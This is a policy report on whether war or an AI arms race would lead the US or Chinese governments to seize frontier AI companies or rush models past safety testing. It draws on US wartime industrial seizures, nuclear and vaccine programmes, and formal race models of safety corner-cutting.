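# Would war or an arms race lead governments to seize or rush advanced AI and skip safety measures?

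## What would count as seizing AI, rushing it or skipping safety

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. A general-purpose model is a computer system that learns from very large amounts of text and other data and can then write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. These developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Chinese companies build the nearest competing models. To control such a model, a government needs access to its weights (the file of numbers that training produces), the staff who know how to run and improve it, or the data centres where it runs.

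States see military value in these models mainly because a system that writes good software can also find flaws in other people's. For this reason, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations that maintain critical software. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites press reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks by June 2026. Other likely uses include intelligence analysis, targeting, logistics and military planning. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* notes that these sums are small compared with a submarine contract, and quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer as saying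 the aim was to maintain "strategic advantage over our adversaries".

The forecast is that a war, a military crisis or a race for better AI would lead governments to take over AI companies, or to push their models into use before testing is finished. This combines several predictions, and some could come true while others fail.

### From reporting duties to ownership

The word "nationalization" is too broad, because a government can gain a great deal of power over an AI company without buying or confiscating anything. In this report, a takeover means that a government gains the final say over an AI company's models, staff or computers, through ownership or legal compulsion. Partial control, which many writers call soft nationalization, means that the company stays private but the government has power over some decisions, such as access, release or permitted use.

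The mildest form of control is a duty to report. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defense. The order made developers of powerful models share their safety-test results with the government and disclose large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but a softer version returned in the autumn of 2026. The administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force and chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their systems, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). In December the six companies that had signed the White House commitments agreed to deadlines for them. By 31 December 2026 each is to hire an outside auditor, form a team to monitor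 model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline to finish, as Stan pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Nothing in these arrangements lets the government stop a release.

A government goes further when it gains a say over the release of models. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day pathway for companies to give the government new models for classified testing before public release. The order does not require licensing, but The Cairo Review reports that some AI executives believe officials now expect early access, so the arrangement may be less voluntary in practice. The government has also directly restricted access to a model. It did so temporarily with Fable 5,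 the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, because officials believed that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic kept its shares, staff and computers throughout, but lost control of a decision about its own product. The company replied that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

Priority access and classified versions are further up the scale. The NSA, for example, reportedly used Mythos when the public could not, with Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. A government could go on to demand separate development for secret work, or a guaranteed share of a company's computing capacity. This comes close to a takeover, because officials who can force a company to turn its data centres over to defence work have the final say over its computers, even if they own no shares in it.

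Government ownership is conventionally considered the strongest form of control, and the United States has a recent precedent for it outside AI development. The Trump administration took a 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025 and announced an investment of about $10 billion. Malay Mail (2026) put the value of the holding at more than $50 billion eight months later. In June 2026 Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both favoured some public ownership of AI companies, according to Lichtenberg, in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). OpenAI reportedly offered Washington a 5 per cent stake in July. When *TIME* magazine asked Trump in September whether he would nationalize the leading AI companies, he said no. Asked about taking shares in them, he answered "I might", according to Stan, in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

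A stake of 5 or 10 per cent would not give the government the final say over a company, and the Fable 5 restriction arguably gave officials more power over a model than such a stake would. This report therefore defines a takeover by who makes the decisions. Share ownership would be an even more misleading measure in China, where the party-state can steer private companies through licences, procurement and the allocation of computing power, and so has less need to own them.

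### Two pressures and three outcomes

Two pressures might lead to advanced AI being rushed and safety measures being skipped. One is a crisis or war between states, in which officials fear that a rival will gain a military advantage. The other is competition between companies for customers, investors and staff, which continues whether or not any government is alarmed. These pressures need different remedies. A treaty with China, for example, would do little to slow a race between two Californian companies to launch a product.

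In practice, it is hard to tell whether a company is rushing because of a foreign rival or for commercial reasons, because it can cite the rival in either case. Forever Wars accuses the industry of citing rivals to justify a pace it wants for commercial reasons. It quotes David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, warning that losing the AI race "would alter the balance of power in the world", and treats such warnings as self-serving. Self-serving talk of a race may still be accurate, but it is weak evidence that officials feel they are in one.

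A takeover, a rush and a skipped safety measure are separate outcomes. A rush means developing or deploying a model faster than its safety testing allows, by shortening, waiving or skipping that testing. A skipped safety measure is any other protection that a company or government leaves out or removes, such as monitoring for misuse, defences against theft of the weights, or safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Combining the pressures with these outcomes gives four claims that events could confirm or refute.

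- Claim 1: In a war or military crisis between states, the US or Chinese government will gain the final say over at least one frontier AI company.
- Claim 2: In such a crisis, a government will cause a company or an armed force to rush a frontier model.
- Claim 3: Competition between companies will produce a rush without any order from a government.
- Claim 4: One of the two pressures will lead a company or a government to drop a safety measure other than testing.

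Judging claims 2 and 3 requires a standard for how much testing a model needs, and no agreed standard exists. The most workable substitute is the developer's own written policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets capability thresholds in cyber operations, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, and requires stronger controls once a model crosses one. A release that breaks such a policy is a fairly clear case of rushing. But a company can rewrite its policy shortly before a release so that the release complies, so a fair test would use the policy in force when work on the model began.

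A problem specific to Claim 1 is that governments could take over AI for reasons other than war or an arms race. The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington towards harder measures: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Only the shock is plainly a crisis between states. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) ties public ownership to financial failure. A state rescue of a bankrupt AI company might well count as a takeover, but it would provide almost no evidence of what governments do in wartime.

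These outcomes also don't have to occur together. A government could seize the leading companies and then slow them down. A single national project has no domestic rival, so it can use part of its lead (how far the front-runner is ahead of the next rival, in months or in benchmark points) for safety work. The Fable 5 episode is a small example of a government slowing AI without a takeover. A government could also rush AI and skip safety without seizing any company. A president could leave them all in private hands, refuse to regulate them and buy whatever they release. Trump ruled out nationalization and repeated his opposition to AI regulation in the same interview, though he also threatened penalties if AI agents broke into government systems.

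Government ownership does not reliably favour caution either. A 2 per cent stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion, which would give a government a financial reason to help the company grow, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) observes.

A government can drop a safety measure without rushing AI. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, over the company's bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, concerned models the government was already using, so it didn't involve shortened testing. It is debatable whether such bans are safety measures. The company considered them conditions of responsible use, but a military customer can reply that no supplier should be able to veto lawful operations. Either way, the dispute belongs under partial control because it was about who decides how the models may be used. It supports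 claim 4 only to the extent that the bans protected people from the model's errors.

### Forecasts and demands

The best-known prediction of a government takeover is from 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former AI company employee, forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Aschenbrenner argued that no private company could protect its model weights from Chinese spies, that a technology of such military importance should not be controlled by a chief executive, and that competing start-ups might race through the most dangerous stage of development. He expected attitudes to change as they did in March 2020, when the United States went within weeks from dismissing Covid to shutting down and spending more than a tenth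 of its annual output. He also expected the government to act late and clumsily, and was not confident that it would run the project well.

Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed. At the end of 2026 the companies are still private, and the merger he expected has not happened. The harder problem is that two people could look at the same arrangements in 2028 and disagree about whether his forecast had come true. He wrote that the government would be "at the helm", which is a takeover, but also that its relationship with the companies might look like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which is closer to partial control.

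The governance researcher Deric Cheng argued in the same year that government control would grow in small steps. The US government has many ways to increase its control, including oversight of daily operations, restrictions on customers, security rules for staff and the purchase of shares. Cheng expected it to use them one after another as its security worries grew, and to turn to full nationalization only as a last resort. He cited the American preference for private competition and the size of the companies, several of which were already worth more than $1 trillion and had built their AI work into the rest of their business. A government that already controls the uses it cares about, such as cyber operations and weapons development, also gains little more from owning the company.

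Events up to December 2026 fit Cheng's account better than Aschenbrenner's. The Cairo Review similarly finds that the United States is far from formal nationalization but that soft nationalization is "already underway". Cheng's argument is weaker for wartime, because most of the obstacles he cites are peacetime ones. Share prices, lawsuits and a dislike of state ownership matter less to a government that believes it may lose a war, and no such crisis has yet tested them.

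Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, is demanding nationalization, not forecasting it. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls the technology a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs and says the public should take it from them. Some readers took this as a call for a bailout. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he answered that the owners should receive nothing, called the matter "a sovereignty question" and named the Defense Production Act (DPA) as the means. He was franker about the legal difficulty in his earlier Forever Wars essay. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry in 1952, and a year later Congress let the DPA's power to requisition property lapse. The remaining powers let the government put its own orders first and, in Ackerman's reading, set terms close to confiscation. He concedes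 that the law may not allow outright nationalization.

In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalization, which he uses more narrowly than most to mean equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. He argues that markets discover which ideas work by letting firms try them and fail, whereas officials who co-own AI systems would have to pick the firms and technical methods themselves. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. His argument concerns innovation, competition and free speech in ordinary times, and he does not say what a government should do if a rival state appeared to be months from a decisive weapon.

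Aschenbrenner and Cheng disagree about what will happen, and governments' actions can settle that. Ackerman and Thierer disagree about what should happen, which depends on whether state control makes the technology safer or more dangerous. Evidence that something will happen doesn't show that it would be good. Aschenbrenner, for example, thought the project was inevitable but was unsure of its merits.

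The report starts with earlier wars, which show how often governments seized private industry and what happened to safety when they did. It then covers why a competitor in a race gains by cutting safety, and how large the safety penalty is, meaning the model performance, computing power or time lost to a safety measure. If the penalty is small, even a frightened government gains little by skipping the measure. The next part covers 2025 and 2026, including the companies' releases, the US government's use of its powers, the US military's treatment of testing, and China's methods of steering its own firms. That record helps in judging whether a takeover would make development safer, putting probabilities on the four claims, and comparing policies. The policies include common rules, which are speed limits or safety requirements that bind every competitor at once.

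## What earlier wars did to private industry and to safety

American presidents repeatedly seized private companies between 1861 and 1952. The most convenient list is in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court ruling that ended President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Felix Frankfurter appended a table of the industrial seizures he could document, with their dates, their causes and what the government changed while it was in control. All of them count as takeovers, though the government hardly ever bought shares.

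### From the railroads of 1861 to the factories of 1945

The earliest takeovers began in April 1861, when bands of southern sympathisers wrecked the railroad and telegraph lines between Washington and Annapolis. To keep the capital connected, Lincoln's War Department took over the lines, repaired them and appointed its own officer to run them, without citing any law. Congress provided a legal basis in January 1862 with the Railroad and Telegraph Act, which let the president take possession of railroads and telegraph lines when public safety required it, and put their staff under military control. The power lasted only as long as the rebellion, and three commissioners were to assess what the government owed the owners. The War Department used the Act to take over telegraph lines in February 1862 and railroads that May. The army supervised the railroads until August 1865, interrupting ordinary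 passenger and freight traffic.

During the First World War, President Wilson took control of the US railroads in December 1917 because they were congested and short of money, some companies refused to work with the government's coordinating board, and a strike was looming. The government kept control until March 1920, sixteen months after the fighting stopped. Hanna's *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009* attributes the owners' acquiescence partly to money. The government promised them their average net operating income for the three years to June 1917, which most of them considered fair or even generous, and they kept title to their assets. Officials then integrated the network, repaired track, raised wages and ordered thousands of new cars and engines. Wilson also took over the telegraph and telephone companies in July 1918, after labour trouble at Western Union,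 and the Post Office ran them for a year.

Radio is the closest of these cases to frontier AI, because it was a young technology that private companies had developed and the armed forces badly wanted. The first radio factory opened only in 1912. When the United States entered the war in April 1917, the Navy took over about 50 commercial stations and closed all the others, along with every amateur operator. It broke patents to speed up innovation, as Hanna describes, and in 1918 it bought installations and patents from two of the main companies. After the war the Navy wanted to keep the industry, but the bills that would have allowed it to do so failed. The Navy objected to the old owners' foreign connections, so instead of returning the industry to them, it passed it to the Radio Corporation of America, a new American company with close ties to General Electric.

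Most of the seizures happened during the Second World War. Frankfurter listed 54 between Pearl Harbor and Japan's surrender, and 47 of them arose from labour disputes. The targets ranged from the nation's coal mines to a single brass works in Minneapolis. The government held some machine shops in Toledo for two days and a machinery company in Boston for three years.

The rates below come from Frankfurter's list, with the steel seizure added. The list leaves out radio, so the figure for the First World War is a little low.

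| Period | Years | Seizures | Seizures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil War, 1861–65 | 4.0 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Peace, 1865–1917 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| First World War, 1917–18 | 1.6 | 11 | 7 |
| Peace, 1918–41 | 23 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Second World War, 1941–45 | 3.7 | 54 | 15 |
| Peace, 1945–50 | 4.9 | 10 | 2 |
| Korean War up to the ruling, 1950–52 | 1.9 | 3 | 1.5 |

The war years averaged about six seizures a year, compared with about one every six years in peacetime. The contrast is even sharper than these rates suggest, because 13 of the 14 peacetime seizures fell either in the six months before Pearl Harbor or in the ten months after Japan surrendered. The other was the seizure of the railroads in 1948.

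These numbers are rough, because an order covering every railroad in the country counts the same as one covering a carpet factory. Historians also split the cases differently. The Independent Institute credits Truman with 28 seizures in labour disputes between April 1945 and August 1946, while Frankfurter's list has about 25 for the same period. More importantly, the rate of 15 a year comes from a country that had turned most of its economy over to war. The Korean War led to three seizures, and presidents later fought long wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan without seizing industrial plants in this way. Applying the 1940s rate to a short or limited conflict would therefore be a mistake.

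Seizure also played only a small part even in the 1940s, when many thousands of firms held war contracts. Pencavel's *American Workers' Experience with Socialism During the World Wars* (2025) describes the wartime state as the dominant, and sometimes the only, buyer of many goods and services. Such a government can direct most companies through its purchase orders and needs to seize only the few that will not or cannot deliver.

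### When owners lost control

The record suggests that presidents replaced the managers of a seized plant when its owners refused orders. Stopped production was a common reason for seizing a plant, since workers had walked out in 37 of the 47 wartime labour cases, but it was rarely a reason for replacing the managers.

According to the Army's official history, *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (Fairchild and Grossman, 1959), the company cooperated in most of the Army's seizures and kept running the plant as the government's agent. In one order, Roosevelt told the Secretary of War to let managers keep their functions "to the maximum degree possible". This makes sense if the purpose was to get strikers back to work, since the managers knew how to run the plant and had usually done nothing to offend the government.

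Managers who defied the government fared worse. The S. A. Woods Company of Boston, which made shells for the Army, had no strike in 1942, but it refused to comply with an order on three union demands from the National War Labor Board, the federal body that settled wartime labor disputes. Roosevelt had the plant seized that August, and when the managers would not cooperate, the War Department hired a Texan maker of cotton machinery to run it for the rest of the war. At Air Associates, an aircraft parts company seized in October 1941, the War Department pressed the board of directors into replacing the managers who had refused to deal with the union. The government returned the plant within two months, and by April 1942 the old managers had regained control.

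The government seized companies for failing to deliver as well as for defying it. Frankfurter listed eight seizures from the Second World War that had nothing to do with labour disputes. The causes included late aircraft, excessive costs, a refusal to accept the Navy's prices and apparent bribes to procurement officers. The government installed new managers or another operator in seven cases and supervised the existing managers in the eighth.

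This matters for AI because a government is unlikely to seize an AI company over a strike. It is much more likely to do so because the company refuses to supply a model, or to supply it on the government's terms. Seven of the eight non-labour seizures came after Pearl Harbor. In another nine wartime cases, Frankfurter recorded no stoppage and cited a War Labor Board recommendation, which suggests that the employer had rejected a ruling. These 16 seizures average about four a year across all of American industry. That is probably an undercount, since some employers who faced strikes were also defiant, but it is a more relevant figure than 15.

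The best-known act of defiance came from Montgomery Ward, a mail-order retailer whose chief executive, Sewell Avery, detested unions and refused to obey the War Labor Board. In April 1944, soldiers carried Avery out of his Chicago office (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020, *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*). His lawyers had argued that a shop selling consumer goods had little to do with the war. The attorney general, Francis Biddle, answered that the company had obtained tens of thousands of priority ratings for scarce supplies by presenting itself as essential to the war effort, and could hardly deny it now. A government could give the same answer to AI companies that tell officials their models are vital to national security.

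About 60 per cent of Americans told Gallup that the seizure was a mistake, and the government gave the company back in less than two weeks. It seized the company again in December 1944, after a strike in Detroit, and kept it for ten months. By then officials were using seizure well beyond war production. In Salem, Massachusetts, the Army had taken over tanneries processing leather for pocketbooks and other civilian goods. Fairchild and Grossman quote an Army labour official who admitted that the government did not care about the leather and wanted to enforce its ban on strikes.

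### The steel seizure and its limits

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry because he believed a nationwide strike would endanger the supply of weapons. The strike was due to begin just after midnight on 9 April, and a few hours earlier he ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of the mills. The secretary told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the government. They obeyed under protest and sued. In June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, ending the seizure after eight weeks.

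The majority reasoned that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution, and Truman had neither. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants to settle labour disputes. The DPA still contained its requisition power at the time, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions and called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Justice Black wrote that keeping labour disputes from stopping production was a job for lawmakers, not for a commander in chief. Justice Douglas added that a seizure obliges the government to compensate the owner, and only Congress can raise the money.

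Truman had some reason to expect that his seizure of the steel mills would stand. Roosevelt had seized 12 plants before Congress passed a general wartime seizure law in June 1943, and by Frankfurter's count existing law covered only three of them. The Independent Institute suggests that Truman's own earlier seizures had made the practice feel routine. His lawyers treated it as routine too. According to Waxman and Weitzman, they copied most of their constitutional argument almost word for word from the Montgomery Ward briefs.

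The *Youngstown* ruling makes it hard for a president to seize a company without authorisation from Congress, but in large wars Congress has given that authorisation quickly. Wilson took over the telephone and telegraph companies six days after signing the resolution that allowed it. The ruling therefore protects companies much less in large wars, which produced most of the seizures, than in limited wars and undeclared crises.

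### Safety in the bomb programmes

Seizure itself seems to have done little to improve or harm safety. Most of the changes in Frankfurter's table concern wages and union rights. The clearest exception is the bituminous coal mines, which Truman seized in 1946. While the government controlled them, the miners' union and the Secretary of the Interior agreed on new safety provisions. Programmes that governments ran or paid for against a deadline provide better evidence about haste.

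Early in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, scientists had to consider whether a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicist Edward Teller reportedly calculated that the heat of a fission explosion might start runaway fusion in the air. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. At least some of them thought the risk serious enough to justify stopping. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes one recollection that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take the chance.

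The physicists settled the matter by calculating whether each newly heated region of air would produce more energy than it lost, which was necessary for fusion between nitrogen nuclei to spread. Hot electrons lose energy quickly as radiation, and most of this escapes because air is so transparent. The physicists deliberately assumed the worst about the unknowns, including how readily nitrogen nuclei react and how much of the energy stays where it is released. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at extreme temperatures, where losses were only about 1.6 times gains, but none of the bombs then under consideration could heat enough air that far. Three of the project's scientists wrote this up in 1946, a year after the first test, and still recommended further work.

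This was a real safety check on a weapon that the government badly wanted. It took only a few physicists and no new experiments, and nobody on the project could have escaped the danger they were checking for. Because the work was secret, outsiders had no chance to find a mistake in it.

The project was more casual about dangers to its own staff. To learn how much plutonium or uranium would sustain a chain reaction, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory brought material together by hand until it almost did. Going slightly too far caused a criticality accident, a burst of radiation that could kill anyone nearby. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian dropped a metal brick onto a plutonium core and died within a month. In May 1946 Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold a metal shell just clear of the same core. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. The laboratory ended hand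 assembly and moved such experiments to remote control only after this second accident.

Both deaths seem more likely to have come from habits left over from the wartime rush than from wartime deadlines. Japan had announced its surrender six days before Daghlian's accident, and Slotin's happened in peacetime. The race itself had also outlasted its original reason, the fear of a German bomb. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but work at Los Alamos did not slow down.

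Deadline pressure is easier to see in the Windscale fire of October 1957. Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, had two reactors that made plutonium for British bombs. The government wanted to explode a hydrogen bomb before an international test ban could prevent it, and hoped that success would persuade Washington to resume sharing nuclear secrets. Meeting that deadline required more plutonium and tritium (a form of hydrogen used in such bombs) than the reactors could easily supply. Engineers trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel cartridges to raise output and loaded new types of cartridge. Managers also waited longer between anneals, the controlled heatings that released energy stored in the reactors' graphite.

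During an anneal on 8 October, operators heated one of the cores a second time because their readings suggested that it was cooling too soon. The instruments were badly placed to show the core's hottest parts, and the operators had no full manual for the procedure. Two days later they found that the core was on fire. They put the fire out on 11 October by using water and shutting off the air. Officials banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland, and later estimates of the number of cancers caused by the fire go as high as about 240. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full report of the inquiry, which stayed secret for 30 years.

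At Windscale, the pressure for output led to a series of small decisions that each reduced the reactor's safety margin. Nobody had ordered the operators to skip a test. An earlier decision had favoured safety over speed, when the physicist John Cockcroft insisted on adding filters to the reactor chimneys although construction was well advanced and colleagues regarded them as a costly delay. In 1957 those filters caught much of the radioactive dust.

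### A crash programme that kept its trials

Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme for Covid vaccines, was at least as rushed. Officials announced it in May 2020 and wanted the first doses by January 2021, although vaccines had usually taken years. Companies usually wait for the results of one trial before paying for the next, and build up large-scale manufacturing near the end. Warp Speed paid them to overlap these steps and to make doses while the trials were still running. If a vaccine failed, the government would throw the doses away. It risked money to save time, while patients remained largely protected.

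The programme kept the large efficacy trials, in which about 30,000 or more volunteers received the vaccine or a placebo. Two of the leading companies paused their trials that autumn while doctors investigated unexplained illnesses. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had to authorise any vaccine, also asked for at least two months of follow-up on half the participants. White House officials objected because this made a vaccine before the November election practically impossible, but the FDA published the standard. It authorised the first two vaccines in December 2020.

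Other governments in the same race approved vaccines before any large trial. China's armed forces approved one for their own use in June 2020, and Russia approved Sputnik V that August after trials on 76 people. Governments facing the same pandemic could therefore choose whether to keep large trials or skip them.

The programmes that kept their safety checks had made them manageable. Warp Speed could spend money to save time, but Britain could not quickly buy another source of plutonium, so it ran its existing reactors harder to increase output. The atmospheric calculation took almost no resources, which helps explain why a secret military project with no outside regulator carried it out.

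It also mattered who had the power to refuse. The FDA was not responsible for meeting Warp Speed's production targets and could legally reject a vaccine. At Windscale, the UK Atomic Energy Authority both produced the plutonium and judged the safety of the reactors. American officials also had a reason to wait because a vaccine does little good if people don't trust it enough to take it, whereas plutonium production did not depend on public trust. These few famous cases can suggest what protects testing under pressure, but they cannot prove it.

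### Where the comparison with AI is weak

A government that seizes a steel mill keeps most of what the mill needs to run, but much of the value of an AI company lies in the knowledge of a small number of staff who can resign, so a seized company might not be able to function. In December 1944, to keep workers in their jobs, the US government began drafting men who left essential war work without permission. More than 12,000 entered the Army this way, yet Fairchild and Grossman conclude that the policy achieved very little and that turnover in war jobs remained enormous. A government that needed an AI company's researchers would have even more reason than Roosevelt did to leave cooperative managers in place.

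Unlike the Los Alamos bombs, AI models are also already in public use, so seizing an AI company could disrupt a service that voters rely on. The telephone takeover of 1918 is a closer precedent. Service was poor under the Post Office, though Hanna reports that people disagreed about whether mismanagement or wartime demand was to blame. Public use also complicates testing. A vaccine trial can count how many people fall ill, and the FDA can wait for the result before anyone outside the trial receives a dose. AI developers keep replacing models that the public is already using, and they have no single agreed measure of whether the next one is safe.

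Finally, private companies built frontier AI first. Governments ran the Manhattan Project and Windscale from the start, so those cases tell us little about how officials treat a company that already has the technology they want. Radio and the Covid vaccines are better guides. The Navy wanted control of the airwaves and had no use for competing stations, so it closed most of them. Under Operation Warp Speed, the government paid the vaccine companies and left them in charge because it wanted as many doses as possible. A government's approach to AI would depend on whether it mainly wanted more from the companies or wanted to keep their models out of other hands.

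## Why a race rewards cutting safety, in models and experiments

The engineers at Windscale ran their reactors harder because their government was in a hurry. A rival can put an AI developer under similar pressure, and economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of when that pressure leads it to cut safety. The models leave out nearly everything about real companies and governments, but they help show what must be true for a competitor to take a risk it fully understands.

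### A race between two teams

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

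How much a team will risk depends on how much it minds losing. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. Once the leader has chosen s, the other team has two options:

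- It can concede. The leader's AI is safe with probability s, so conceding is worth s(1 − e).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It then wins, but its AI is safe only with that lower probability, so overtaking is worth just under s − D.

The second team concedes as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, which leaves a disaster risk of 1 − D/e. If D is larger than e, it chooses complete safety.

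Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so a lead of 0.2 equals a fifth of the speed a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. The second team's expected payoff is then 0.3 whether it concedes (0.5 × 0.6) or overtakes (0.5 − 0.2), so it has no reason to cut safety further. If a war raises enmity to 1 while the lead stays at 0.2, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent. The table shows the risk for other combinations of lead and enmity.

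| Lead (D) | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.7 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 75% | 86% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 50% | 71% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 43% | 60% |

In this example, the leading team cuts safety because the other team is close enough to threaten it. A leader far enough ahead can be careful even in a bitter rivalry. The formula assumes that complete safety lowers a team's capability by a full unit. If it lowered capability by only half a unit, the effect would be the same as doubling the lead.

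A war would not necessarily raise enmity to 1. The Manhattan Project veteran who recalled that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk igniting the atmosphere was expressing an enmity below 1 during a world war. Some leaders might instead prefer a shared disaster to an enemy's victory, which would be an enmity above 1. Armstrong and his co-authors left that case out of their analysis.

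Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the race is safer when teams know less about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams at an enmity of 1, with capabilities drawn at random from a range twice as wide as the safety scale, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if both teams know both capabilities. A leader that can see a rival close behind knows it has to give up safety to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows neither capability would be adding risk without knowing whether that would help it win.

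With five teams instead of two, those three figures become 60, 67 and 67 per cent. More competitors usually mean more danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by cutting corners. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than corner-cutting. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win in a crowded field.

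### How much of the danger comes from racing

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much faster companies would develop AI when competing than under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each divide their computing power between serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. At full speed, they devote half of it to capability research and 5 per cent to safety research, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

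The calculation starts with the hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe, meaning a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × rate of progress] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term, h(F), is the danger of using a model of that capability, which accumulates every month. The second term is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it grows with the speed of progress. Safety knowledge reduces both. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

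Slowing down therefore exposes the world to each generation of models for longer, but the world knows more about safety when each one arrives. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan assumes a probability of 75 per cent for a takeoff at full speed, which corresponds to an H of 1.39.

Two forces push companies to go faster than they would if they chose their speed together. The first is competition for a commercial prize. In the baseline case, arriving a year before both rivals, instead of at the same time, raises a company's chance of winning from a third to 55 per cent. The second is the hazard externality, the risk that one company's speed imposes on the others. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future profits of all three, but a company deciding whether to speed up counts only its own loss.

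Gan combines these forces by calculating how large a cut in the total hazard would persuade a company to accept one more month of delay. Under a common rule, the three companies delay together and none loses ground, so the cut only has to offset the ordinary discount on later profits, 0.0025 a month. A racing company needs a cut three times as large, 0.0075, because it counts only a third of the loss. It needs another 0.075 to make up for worse odds of winning the prize: 0.075 (how much a month matters in the contest) × 2 (the number of rivals) × 0.5 (the prize's share of everything at stake). The total is 0.0825, 33 times the cut needed under a common rule.

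| Arrangement | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
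| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A research share of 0.06 per cent is close to a halt, but companies still finish in under six years because their computing power keeps doubling every six months and the models help with the research. A milder rule, which delays the end of the takeoff by no more than a year, leaves the probability of catastrophe at 47 per cent. This result is less reassuring than the headline figures because a government willing to agree to any limit would probably accept a one-year delay much more readily than a four-year one.

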